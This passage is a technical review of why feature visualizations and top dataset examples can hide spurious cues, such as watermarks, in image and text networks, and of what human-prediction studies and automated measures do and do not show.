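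Sampling only at extreme activations can also hide a cue. Zhou and colleagues sampled pictures for one feature at increasing activation. At lower levels, the pictures showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. At high levels, they always contained a ball, and the surroundings varied. A viewer who saw only the high-activation pictures would have missed the court. This is only one example, but it is a good reason to sample at several values of β.

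Their sampler, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture through many small denoising steps. At each step the model estimates the finished picture. EnergyDPS computes the unit's activation on this estimate and the gradient of that activation with respect to the current noisy image. It then adds a change in the gradient's direction, scaled by β, to the normal denoising step.

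The push only approximates sampling from q_β, because the exact correction depends on the tilted distribution at every noise level, which is generally unknown. The researchers also switch the push off when the activation passes a preset cap. The pictures may therefore not appear in the proportions the formula gives, and the push does not favor a cue whose effect lies entirely above the cap.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a network that produces general-purpose descriptions of images rather than class scores. The features they studied were directions found by a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, which expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For 100 random features, they tuned the methods to reach similar activations and compared the resulting images on two automatic measures of quality, QualiCLIP and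 NRQM. Four people who did not know which method had made the images also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept.

| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Clarity, average of four people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 |
| EnergyDPS, generator trained only on faces | Not reported | 0.48 | 6.74 | Not reported |

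The clarity figures are averages of all four people's ratings in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which match the averages for only the first three people. EnergyDPS ranks first with or without the fourth person, and two AI raters also ranked it first. The people differed widely: one gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57.

The comparison with MACO is less certain than it looks in the table. The appendix expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes a method that adjusts pixels directly and encourages stability under simple transformations. The published MACO adjusts Fourier phases and holds magnitudes constant. If the experiment followed the appendix, the MACO row reports results for a different method.

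More importantly for spurious cues, none of these measures tests whether the concept people see is the one the unit responds to. The experiment had no planted cue and no known right answer. It supports the claim that EnergyDPS makes clearer pictures, but provides little evidence about what the pictures leave out.

### What a generator leaves out

The last row of the table shows that the quality measures are not very sensitive to what a generator leaves out. The generator in that row was trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, so its training data lacked nearly everything in ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues call the drop in quality noticeable and conclude that a narrow prior can distort the pictures. But NRQM hardly changed, and the generator still scored higher than MACO on both measures.

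Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that the model relies on but that does not look natural. Watermarks and hospital tags are obvious candidates because they are part of the image file but not of the scene, and someone assembling photographs for a generator may have good reasons to remove them.

One remedy is to train the generator on the classifier's training images, so that it may learn the spurious cue. It may still fail to learn rare cues, and this training makes it more likely that a visualization will show a cue the classifier does not use.

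### What a generator adds

Nguyen and colleagues used a generator to produce an image of a lawn mower on grass, and took the grass as evidence that the neuron had learned to attend to it. This inference holds only if the generator could just as easily have produced the mower without grass. But the generator was trained on ImageNet, as was the classifier, so it may have added the grass because lawn mowers usually appear on grass in those images.

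The tilted distribution shows how misleading such a background can be. Suppose 95% of the generator's pictures of mowers contain grass, which is odds of 19 to 1, and let d be the amount by which grass changes the unit's activation on a mower. Among pictures of mowers sampled from q_β,

odds of grass = 19 · exp(βd)

If grass has no effect on the unit's activation, d is 0 and 95% of the pictures still contain grass. At β = 1, the share is 98% if grass raises the activation by 1 and 87% if grass lowers it by 1. In all three cases, a viewer would see grass in nearly every picture and would probably attribute it to the classifier.

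Activation maximization picks one image instead of sampling many, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. It could leave out grass that lowers the activation, provided some code produces a mower on bare ground. If no code does, grass appears regardless of its effect on the activation. Nguyen and colleagues report evidence that the global structure of their images does not come from the generator, but the grass could still come from it.

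The formula also suggests comparing two rates: how often the generator draws grass with mowers when nothing pushes it towards the unit, and how often it does so in pictures made for the unit. Only a difference between the two is evidence about the unit. Telling 95% from 98% would take several hundred pictures of each kind, and EnergyDPS needs about a minute and a half per picture on an H100, a fast data-centre GPU. This is feasible for a handful of suspicious units, but few people would do it for every unit.

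Zhou and colleagues added a term to EnergyDPS that rewarded pictures for matching a written description of a great white shark. As they strengthened the term, their score for the match rose from 4 to 41 and the content of the pictures changed greatly, but the activation stayed between 16 and 18. A high activation therefore does not show that everything in the picture, or even its main subject, is there because of the unit.

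*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes a more direct way to find out which parts of an image matter. The method gives every pixel an opacity as well as a colour, and lays the image over a new random background at each step. The objective is the activation multiplied by one minus the average opacity, so making unimportant parts transparent increases it. If the mower unit ignored the grass, the grass should fade. The published method uses no trained generator, which also avoids one source of added backgrounds.

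Transparency cannot reveal a cue that works only when the object is absent, such as the watermark w in o + 0.9w(1 − o), because the watermark would fade along with the irrelevant background.

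## How the choice of images and units hides a cue

Researchers often check a synthesized image against dataset examples, because a real photograph contains nothing that an image generator added. But this check can fail to show whether a unit responds to the background. If a generator has learned to draw lawn mowers on grass, the dataset examples will probably show grass too, whether or not the unit responds to it.

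### When the object and the cue share a photograph

Top photographs can fail to separate a dog's eyes from its face, just as they can fail to separate the bird from its branch. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give the dog example in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

A short calculation shows how little such photographs prove. Suppose 98% of a class's photographs carry a watermark, and a viewer looks at nine of them, the number of reference images that Zimmermann and colleagues showed people for each unit. If the nine are a random draw from the class, the chance that at least one lacks the watermark is

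1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17

If the unit responds only to the watermark, all nine photographs will carry it, but there is an 83% chance that they all will even if the unit ignores it. Seeing nine watermarks therefore multiplies the odds that the unit responds only to the watermark, rather than ignoring it, by just 1/0.83, or 1.2. A viewer who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the unit responds only to the watermark at 55%. If the unit ignores the watermark, the viewer would need to look at 149 photographs to have a 95% chance of seeing one without it.

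If a unit ignores the watermark, its top nine images will include photographs without it about as often as a random draw would, provided those photographs are otherwise similar to the rest. Such photographs will be even rarer in the top nine for a unit that responds to the watermark. This problem adds to the statistical biases that Zhou and colleagues found in top-image retrieval, and a better cutoff would not remove it.

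If even one photograph without the watermark strongly excites the unit, the unit does not need the watermark. The watermark may still have an effect. For example, a unit that computes max(o, w), where o and w indicate the presence of the object and the watermark, responds as strongly to the object alone as to both together. Photographs with the watermark but without the object could settle this, but they belong to other classes, so a search within one class will miss them.

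### How the dataset changes the apparent meaning

A cue that is absent from the searched images cannot appear among the dataset examples. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* acknowledges the same limit for its method. The method maps a network's activations on a million ImageNet training images, so it can show only activations that occur in that sample. Searching the training data avoids this problem for cues the network learned there, but an outside auditor may not have that data. For example, a hospital that tests a purchased X-ray classifier on its own images will not find another hospital's tags in them.

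The choice of dataset can also change what a unit seems to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, demonstrated this with text. BERT is a language network whose final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They ran the same unmodified network on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at the sentences that excited each neuron most. For neuron 221 they found three different patterns:

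| Text searched | Sentences | What the top sentences for neuron 221 have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Sentences from online novels | 198,085 | Somebody takes an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |
| A random part of Wikipedia | 203,736 | Not reported |

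To see how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether these were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 sets for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons), and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. That average appears to rest on a small sample, because the paper's counts add up to only 25 sets, and 25 neurons in four collections would have given 100.

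The result for random directions is the most worrying, since nobody had a reason to expect them to mean anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this result partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to be neighbours with a common theme. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the activation space, and a simple classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. Changing the collection therefore changes which neighbours are the most extreme. The annotators' imagination also contributed, as one found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

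Some meanings did hold up across collections. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a common word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one collection, and for 1.9% in all four. Chance would give 1.7% in one collection and far less in all four.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports a partly similar result for image networks. It tested three methods that match a network's behaviour to labelled concepts. Each method gave very different explanations when used with two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103). Although these methods do more than display top images, they depend on the choice of photographs in the same way.

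Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. Searching them separately is better than pooling them, because in 62% of the study's comparisons between two collections, the activations of the two top-ten lists did not overlap. A pooled top ten would then have contained nothing from the lower-scoring collection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) similarly acknowledges that, even in its large and varied text collection, a neuron's top examples may all come from one kind of text if the neuron peaks only in that kind.

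### Several meanings in one unit

A unit can respond to several unrelated things even within one dataset. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives superposition as a reason single neurons often respond strongly to concepts that people see as unrelated.

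Synthesized images for polysemantic units, which respond to several concepts, often mix unrelated objects and textures, as *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) notes. When a synthesized image shows only one of the concepts, dataset examples may also miss the others if some concepts activate the unit more strongly than others, as happens in the ResNet-50 unit for snow and dog-like animals. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that in language model neurons, the activations for different concepts formed separate bell curves with little overlap.

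If an image unit behaves like this, a cue with a lower activation distribution has almost no chance of appearing among the top images. Suppose car photographs have an average activation of 8 and watermarked photographs an average of 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 car photographs, the ninth-highest activation is about 10.4. Fewer than one watermarked photograph in ten million would reach that, although a classifier can still use an activation of 5.

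*DUNE* (2026) separates a unit's meanings by their causes inside the network. For each strong response, it measures how much every unit in the previous layer contributed, then groups responses with similar contributions. A unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans should yield three groups. This could help with spurious cues, because a watermark and an object may excite a unit through different earlier units even if they always appear in the same photographs. But the method can group only responses to the images it is given.

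### Drawing more than one facet

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, tried to draw each of a unit's facets, the different kinds of image that excite it. For a class, their method works as follows:

1. Run the class's roughly 1,300 training photographs through the network and record 4,096 activations for each from a late layer.
2. Compress these activations to 50 numbers and then to a point on a plane, so that similar photographs lie close together.
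3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximization from each average instead of from noise.

For "grocery store", the method generated images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront. For "fishing reel", it generated close-ups of reels, reels beside fish on grass, and people fishing at sea.

The fishing reels also strongly hinted at a spurious cue. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues started the ascent from blends of two training photographs. When the starting image contained a fish, the ascent produced more fish and no reels, although it was set up to raise the score for "fishing reel". Their prior was a smoothness penalty with small random shifts, which wouldn't add fish by itself, so the fish probably did raise the score. Most of the ten facets were close-ups of reels, and someone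 who saw only one of those would have had no reason to suspect fish. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether fish were a cue by erasing them from real photographs.

This method takes its starting images from the dataset, so it can miss cues that are very common or very rare there. Clusters separate photographs by their differences. If 98% of the photographs carry the watermark, nearly every starting image contains it, and no cluster represents "object without watermark". A cue in 1% of the photographs appears in only 13 of them, fewer than the 15 that go into a single average, and the method may well absorb those 13 into a larger cluster. The user also has to choose the number of clusters by hand, and Nguyen and colleagues call finding the true number an open question.

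Even starting the ascent from a suitable image may not help. The ascent produced whole peppers when it started from photographs of stuffed or cut-open ones. The network may never have learned about the stuffing, or the ascent may reach the peak for whole peppers from more distant starting points. For one hidden unit, starting images of a white photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. *Feature Visualization* reports limited success with this approach.

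A diversity term needs no clusters. To measure how alike two images are, *Feature Visualization* computes for each a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is

G_ij = sum over positions of (response of i) × (response of j)

It then subtracts from the objective the cosine similarity between the tables for every pair of images. In one case, a single ascent had suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit detected fur. The dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

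But the pressure to differ can itself add unrelated details, such as the eyes that *Feature Visualization* mentions. The images can also differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that detects balls, they showed various round objects but did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf balls. Small cues are also easy to miss, because G adds up responses over the whole image and so mostly reflects overall texture. A watermark that covers 1% of the positions may barely change G, and drawing one does little to improve the objective.

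### Cues that act through many units

Seeing every facet of every unit would still not be enough if each unit carried only a trace of the cue. Let a watermark raise 200 of ResNet-50's 2,048 penultimate activations by 0.1 each, and let the class give each of them a weight of 0.1. The logit then rises by

200 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2

This multiplies the odds of the class by e², or about 7.4, which is enough to change many decisions. But if each unit reaches an activation of 5 on the images that activate it most, the watermark accounts for only 2% of that, so it could be missing from all 200 visualizations.

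One remedy is to visualize a direction that combines the 200 units. Class-wise neural PCA looks for such directions in the activations of one class. The entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are such directions too, and the autoencoder approximates a vector of activations a as

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is a direction in the dictionary and each f is the strength of a feature. Training minimizes the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so that few features are active at once. A cue that acts through 200 neurons may then get a feature of its own.

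The penalty can also favor merging the object and the watermark into one feature. Suppose they correspond to two perpendicular directions of length 1, each present with strength 1. Two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. One feature pointing halfway between the two directions reproduces the same activations with a strength of √2, which adds only about 1.41. If 98% of the photographs contain both, the penalty favors the combined feature, which carries the confounding in the photographs into the dictionary.

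People also have to work out what each feature means, usually from dataset examples. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, retrieves images with similar features. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) avoids this step by selecting features that are more active on images with a spurious cue than on images without it, but this requires someone to have already labelled the cue. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used learned features to trace predictions and recovered the spurious cues in seven ImageNet classes, including graffiti on freight cars. But earlier work had already reported cues in all seven classes, and the researchers chose images that contained them.

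*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) aims to find such cues automatically. Among the concepts a model relies on, it calls a concept causal if it often occurs with the class in an unbiased environment, and spurious if it rarely does. In data where 98% of the photographs carry the watermark, this rule would count the watermark as causal, so the method needs some source of unbiased information.

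A readable feature may also contribute little to a classifier's decision. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that blurring the image regions where selected features were active lowered an aircraft classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features themselves had much smaller effects and never changed the final prediction, so the classifier evidently used those regions through other features as well.

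### Choosing examples by relevance

How strongly a unit activates can differ greatly from how much it contributes to the decision. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) therefore rank images by the unit's contribution, or relevance, to the score of a chosen class. They call this relevance maximization, though it selects real images rather than synthesizing new ones.

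To compute relevance, the method starts with the class's score and works backwards through the layers. Each unit j passes its relevance R_j to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input i has activation a_i and weight w_ij, and all the contributions to j add up to z_j, then i receives

R_i←j = (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j

The relevance of i is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it.

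Ranking photographs by activation and by relevance can give different orders even in a tiny network. Let the score be x₁ − x₂, or zero if that is negative. One photograph gives x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 12, so the score is zero and x₁ has no relevance. Another gives x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, so the score is 3 and x₁ receives a relevance of (4/3) · 3 = 4. For x₁, activation ranks the first photograph higher, while relevance ranks the second higher.

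This difference exposed a watermark when Achtibat and colleagues examined how VGG-16 scored a photograph from the ImageNet class "safe". An attribution map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the photograph, where there was a watermark. Several channels contributed to the score from that band, including channel 361 of one layer. The images that excited this channel most showed spider webs and whiskers, which suggested that it detected thin white lines. The images in which it was most relevant mostly showed written characters.

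The researchers then looked for other classes in which the channel was relevant and found similar watermarks in "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". The marks were faint and easy to miss, but maps of the channel's relevance showed where they were. The channel also had legitimate uses, such as recognizing a puma's whiskers, so deleting it could reduce accuracy on other classes.

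To test how much the watermark mattered, they set the 20 most relevant channels in that region to zero, one after another. The channels contributed to the prediction but did not determine it, because the network had other evidence for the safe. The test changed the network rather than the photograph, so it also removed whatever else those channels detected.

The two selections can also differ when there is no watermark. Another channel responded most strongly to brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but its top three classes by relevance were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". It was the second most relevant channel in its layer for the top alligator photograph, with 5.1% of the total relevance, but ranked only 27th, with 0.8%, for the ambulance photograph that activated it most.

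It is less clear how often the rankings diverge this much. Achtibat and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.11 between average activation and average relevance, but that figure compares neurons at different positions within one channel. For one strongly activated neuron, the correlation across images was 0.55. This second figure bears more directly on choosing images, and it suggests that the images selected by activation and by relevance often overlap. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both.

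Relevance maximization still searches a dataset, so it cannot find a cue that the dataset lacks. It also cannot show which of two things in a photograph activated a unit if they always occur together. A relevance map can help if they are in different places, as a watermark and a safe may be, but it is less useful for a dog's eyes and face. The researchers found the safe example because they began with a photograph that had a watermark.

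They also tested their explanations on people. They trained one network to use a thick black border around the image and another to ignore it. They then asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. With relevance maps and relevance-based examples, people recognized the border's influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time. With Grad-CAM, the best of the four attribution methods they compared, the figures were 75% and 53%.

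These participants knew which cue to look for, so the result is weak evidence about cues that nobody suspects. No group saw examples chosen by activation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing them by relevance.

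## Tests on ordinary networks: processing paths and human predictions

Many of the examples so far were simple functions or hypothetical datasets. They show that a visualization can miss a cue, but not how well visualizations describe an ordinary network. Researchers have tested this on trained networks in which nobody had planted anything. They have compared how a network processes visualizations with how it processes photographs, and they have asked people to predict a unit's behaviour using visualizations.

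### Does a visualization take the same path as a photograph?

A visualization of the class "cat" should show the features the network uses to recognize cats in photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* argues that if it does, it should activate roughly the same neurons as those photographs do as it passes through the network.

Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that one unit responded to photographs of feathers while its visualization showed a donut. A small added classifier distinguished photographs from visualizations with 99.49% accuracy and sent each kind of image along a different route. An unaltered network has no such classifier, but the experiment gave them reason to suspect that it might still process the two kinds of image differently.

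To find out, they used an unaltered Inception-V1 and visualized units in its last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each, and dropped the photographs that the network misclassified. For each layer, they then computed the Spearman correlation between the activations that two images produce. This measure replaces every activation with its rank among the layer's n activations. If d_i is the difference between the two ranks of activation i, and there are no ties,

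ρ = 1 − 6·Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a layer has four neurons, with activations of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for a photograph. A visualization with activations of 50, 20, 4 and 1 gives ρ = 1 because the order is the same, so stronger activations alone do not lower ρ. A visualization with activations of 1, 20, 4 and 50 gives ρ = −0.8.

Any two images have something in common, so the researchers rescaled the result:

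score = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

Here ρ_vis is the average correlation between a class's photographs and its visualizations, ρ_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and ρ_diff is the average correlation between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 when the visualization resembles the class's photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 when it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

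The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, then rose. In those early and middle layers, a photograph of a cat resembled a visualization of "cat" no more than it resembled a photograph of a pizza. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues would accept differences in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures. But they argue that a good visualization should match photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects and complex concepts, and the low scores extended into the middle of the network.

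Visualizations might score badly only because they look unlike anything in ImageNet. To test this, the researchers recomputed ρ_same and ρ_diff with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. With both collections, two photographs of the same class still had more similar activations than an ImageNet photograph and a visualization did, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the low scores. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that visualizations may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is, which seems likely given how easily their classifier recognized visualizations.

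The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The researchers left out a layer only if ρ_same and ρ_diff differed by less than 0.01. If they differ by 0.02, an error of 0.01 in ρ_vis changes the score by 0.5, although smoothing across neighbouring layers reduces such noise. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so layout alone can lower the score even if the same channels respond. Photographs tend to have the object near the middle, while a visualization often repeats it across the image.

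### Why passing would not be enough

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a misleading visualization could pass their check. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass alone. If its visualization shows realistic cows on grass, the image will excite much the same neurons as photographs of cows, so it will pass, but a viewer will not learn that the unit ignores the cow. Dataset examples have the same weakness, and they pass automatically because they are photographs.

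They do consider passing the test necessary. This is reasonable for a visualization meant to represent a whole photograph, but less so for one meant to isolate a cause. If a classifier recognizes a class by its watermark alone, the most informative picture would show the watermark on a blank background, which would activate few of the neurons that respond to the rest of a photograph. Adding the object would probably raise the score but make the picture more misleading.

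The same problem arises when judging newer methods. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes one should run the check. But a high score would be weaker evidence for a method such as VITAL, which aligns its images with real ones. Optimizing an image to produce the activations typical of a class's photographs pushes the score towards 1, regardless of which parts of the photographs the unit uses. If 98% of those photographs carry a watermark, the typical activations include those the watermark produces.

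### Can people predict what excites a unit?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether visualizations help people predict how a unit responds to photographs. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks looked at nine images that strongly excited a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that excited it least. These reference images were either all synthesized or all photographs. The participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and chose the one they thought excited it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

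Participants chose correctly in 82% (± 4 points) of trials with synthesized references and 92% (± 2 points) with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. Without references, they did little better than guessing. If people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of p means they know it in 2p − 1 of the trials, which is 64% with synthesized references and 84% with photographs.

The second experiment tested 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, on different channels. With the same kind of display as in the first experiment, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthesized images. With a single reference image, as publications often show, it was 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthesized image. Laypeople did about as well as experts. In the first experiment, channels the researchers had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random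 ones, so flattering examples in publications are probably not the main problem.

Synthesized images clearly carry information about units. But Borowski and colleagues designed the task to produce the best possible performance, and caution that results might differ with less extreme photographs.

People can also choose correctly without knowing what a unit detects. If the references show dogs in snow, a new photograph of a dog in snow is the right choice whether the unit responds to the dog, the snow or both. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not explain how they had. A correct choice therefore does not show that someone has identified the feature, which they need to do to find a spurious cue.

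A viewer can even succeed at the task while being wrong about what the unit detects. Suppose a unit responds only to a watermark that appears only on photographs of safes. In each pair, the photograph that activates the unit more shows a safe with a watermark, and the other shows neither. A viewer who believes the unit detects safes will choose correctly every time.

### Covering part of a photograph

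Covering part of a photograph can separate things that usually occur together. Zimmermann and colleagues used this in 2021 to test whether visualizations help people understand what causes a unit's response. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered, about a sixth of the 224 × 224 image. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more, so guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

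The experiment had five conditions, with 50 crowd workers in each. Two of the researchers also completed every condition, to estimate how well experts could do.

| Nine reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthesized images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
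| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthesized images and photographs each improved the crowd workers' accuracy by 7 points over having no references. With margins of 3 to 4 points, the experiment could have missed a small difference between them, but it does not support the idea that synthesized images are better at isolating causes. Combining the two kinds of image brought no further improvement. This weakens the case for the common advice to look at visualizations and dataset examples together, although people with more time and more images might do better.

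Two simple rules did nearly as well as the participants. Always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast. The participants' 60% accuracy without references probably reflects similar habits. These habits would mislead people about a unit that responds to a watermark in the corner, because covering the main object would barely affect it. The average may therefore overstate how well people would do on the units that matter most for finding spurious cues.

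People who saw the same synthesized images also often disagreed, so one person's interpretation of a visualization is a poor guide to how another person will interpret it. The researchers measured agreement between pairs of participants with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.14 for people who saw synthesized images, 0.33 for those who saw photographs and 0.28 for those who saw no references.

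Photographs had a clear advantage in the first task but not in this one. This may be because both copies here show the same scene, so matching a scene to the reference photographs no longer helps. The move from the laboratory to crowd workers probably does not explain the difference, because Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task with crowd workers and found the same advantage for photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that photographs did better in the first task because networks process visualizations along different paths. That may contribute, but they checked only units in the last layer, whereas the participants judged units in earlier layers.

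### Larger and newer networks

Inception-V1 is a small network, with 6.8 million parameters, and larger ones might be easier to interpret. In a network with more units, there is less need for several features to share a unit, and training on more data might lead a network to use features closer to those people use. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by using Borowski and colleagues' first task on nine networks, including Inception-V1. The largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

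For each network, the researchers chose 84 units at random and had 30 crowd workers judge each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks, and none was easier to interpret than Inception-V1. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse.

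Synthesized images again helped less than photographs. Visualizations of an adversarially robust ResNet-50 were substantially more helpful than those of the ordinary one, which fits the view that robust training makes visualizations more meaningful, but photographs were still far more helpful for that network. People's predictions from synthesized images also tended to be less accurate for networks that were better classifiers.

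These scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder. For ResNet-50 and a version trained on the larger dataset, they kept the same references but had people judge less extreme photographs. At the 99th percentile, where one photograph in a hundred excites the unit more, accuracy with synthesized references fell almost to 50%. Accuracy with photographs as references also dropped markedly, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

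The change is substantial because each ImageNet class accounts for only about 0.1% of the photographs. If a unit responds mainly to one class, a photograph at the 99th percentile probably belongs to another. Zimmermann and colleagues defend the harder task by noting that a unit's activations have a smooth distribution with a single peak, which suggests that the unit responds to the same kind of thing across its range. But a single peak can include several kinds of response, as with the ResNet-50 unit for snow and dog-like animals. A cue in 1% of the photographs may be too rare to form a visible peak of its own.

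The harder task covers activations that the network uses, even if it is unfair to the viewer. Oikarinen and Weng found that most of a ResNet-50 channel's effect comes from images outside its top 10%. A spurious cue could therefore have much of its effect at activation levels where people learned almost nothing from the synthesized images.

Zimmermann and colleagues think that testing more models would be unlikely to change the findings much. The evidence suggests that size or accuracy alone does not make units readable. But results from nine networks, all from 2023 or earlier, cannot show how readable the units of later networks are, especially networks designed to be interpretable.

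### Measuring interpretability without people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that asking people about all of Inception-V1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* so that others could build an automated substitute. They also tried to predict how well people did on a unit from how concentrated its activation is within an image and from how few images activate it, but neither predictor was reliable. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel proposed an automated measure in *Measuring mechanistic interpretability at scale without humans*.

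*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces four other automated measures. The method first converts example images into representations of their meaning. The "clarity" measure rates how easy a common theme is to recognize in a unit's examples, and "polysemanticity" indicates whether the examples contain several distinct meanings. The other two compare units' concepts for similarity and redundancy. The researchers also ran user studies to check their measures of clarity, polysemanticity and similarity against human perception.

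Such measures could help decide which units to examine more closely, since a picture that nobody can interpret is unlikely to reveal a cue. A high score is less informative, because even a measure that predicted people's scores perfectly would give a high score to a unit that people predict well for the wrong reason.

### Predicting a unit and finding an error

*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes between helping people predict a model and helping them correct it:

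explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

debugging utility = P(error fixed with the explanation) − P(error fixed without it)

By the first formula, synthesized images were worth about 30 points in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment and 7 in the occlusion experiment. None of these experiments measured the second quantity, because participants did not have to name a feature, decide whether it belonged to a class or say whether the classifier relied on it.

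The averages could also hide a complete failure on spurious cues. If one unit in 50 responds to such a cue and people always misjudge that unit, an average of 67% on the other units becomes about 66% overall. The researchers chose units largely at random and did not record which ones, if any, responded to spurious cues.

Searching a whole network for neurons that respond to a spurious cue can also produce many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of ResNet-50's 2,048 penultimate neurons respond to the cue, and that a viewer can tell whether a neuron does so with 82% accuracy. That figure comes from the first prediction task, and nobody has shown that it carries over to this harder judgment. At that accuracy, the viewer would correctly flag about 16 neurons and wrongly flag about 365. Only 4% of the flagged neurons would respond to the cue, so the viewer would need a further test to identify them.

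Poor predictions are evidence against relying on visualizations, because a person who can't tell which part of a photograph activates a unit is unlikely to notice that the unit responds to the wrong part. Good predictions are much weaker evidence for relying on visualizations, because people can predict well while confusing an object with its usual surroundings. Researchers need a network with a known error to measure directly how often people find it, as in surveys that ask people to identify a trojan from visualizations.

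## Experiments with planted cues

Researchers can create a network with a known error by planting a cue in its training data. They then apply an explanation method and check whether it reveals the cue. Because they know what they planted, they can tell whether the explanation is right, which they can't do when a network has learned a cue that nobody noticed.

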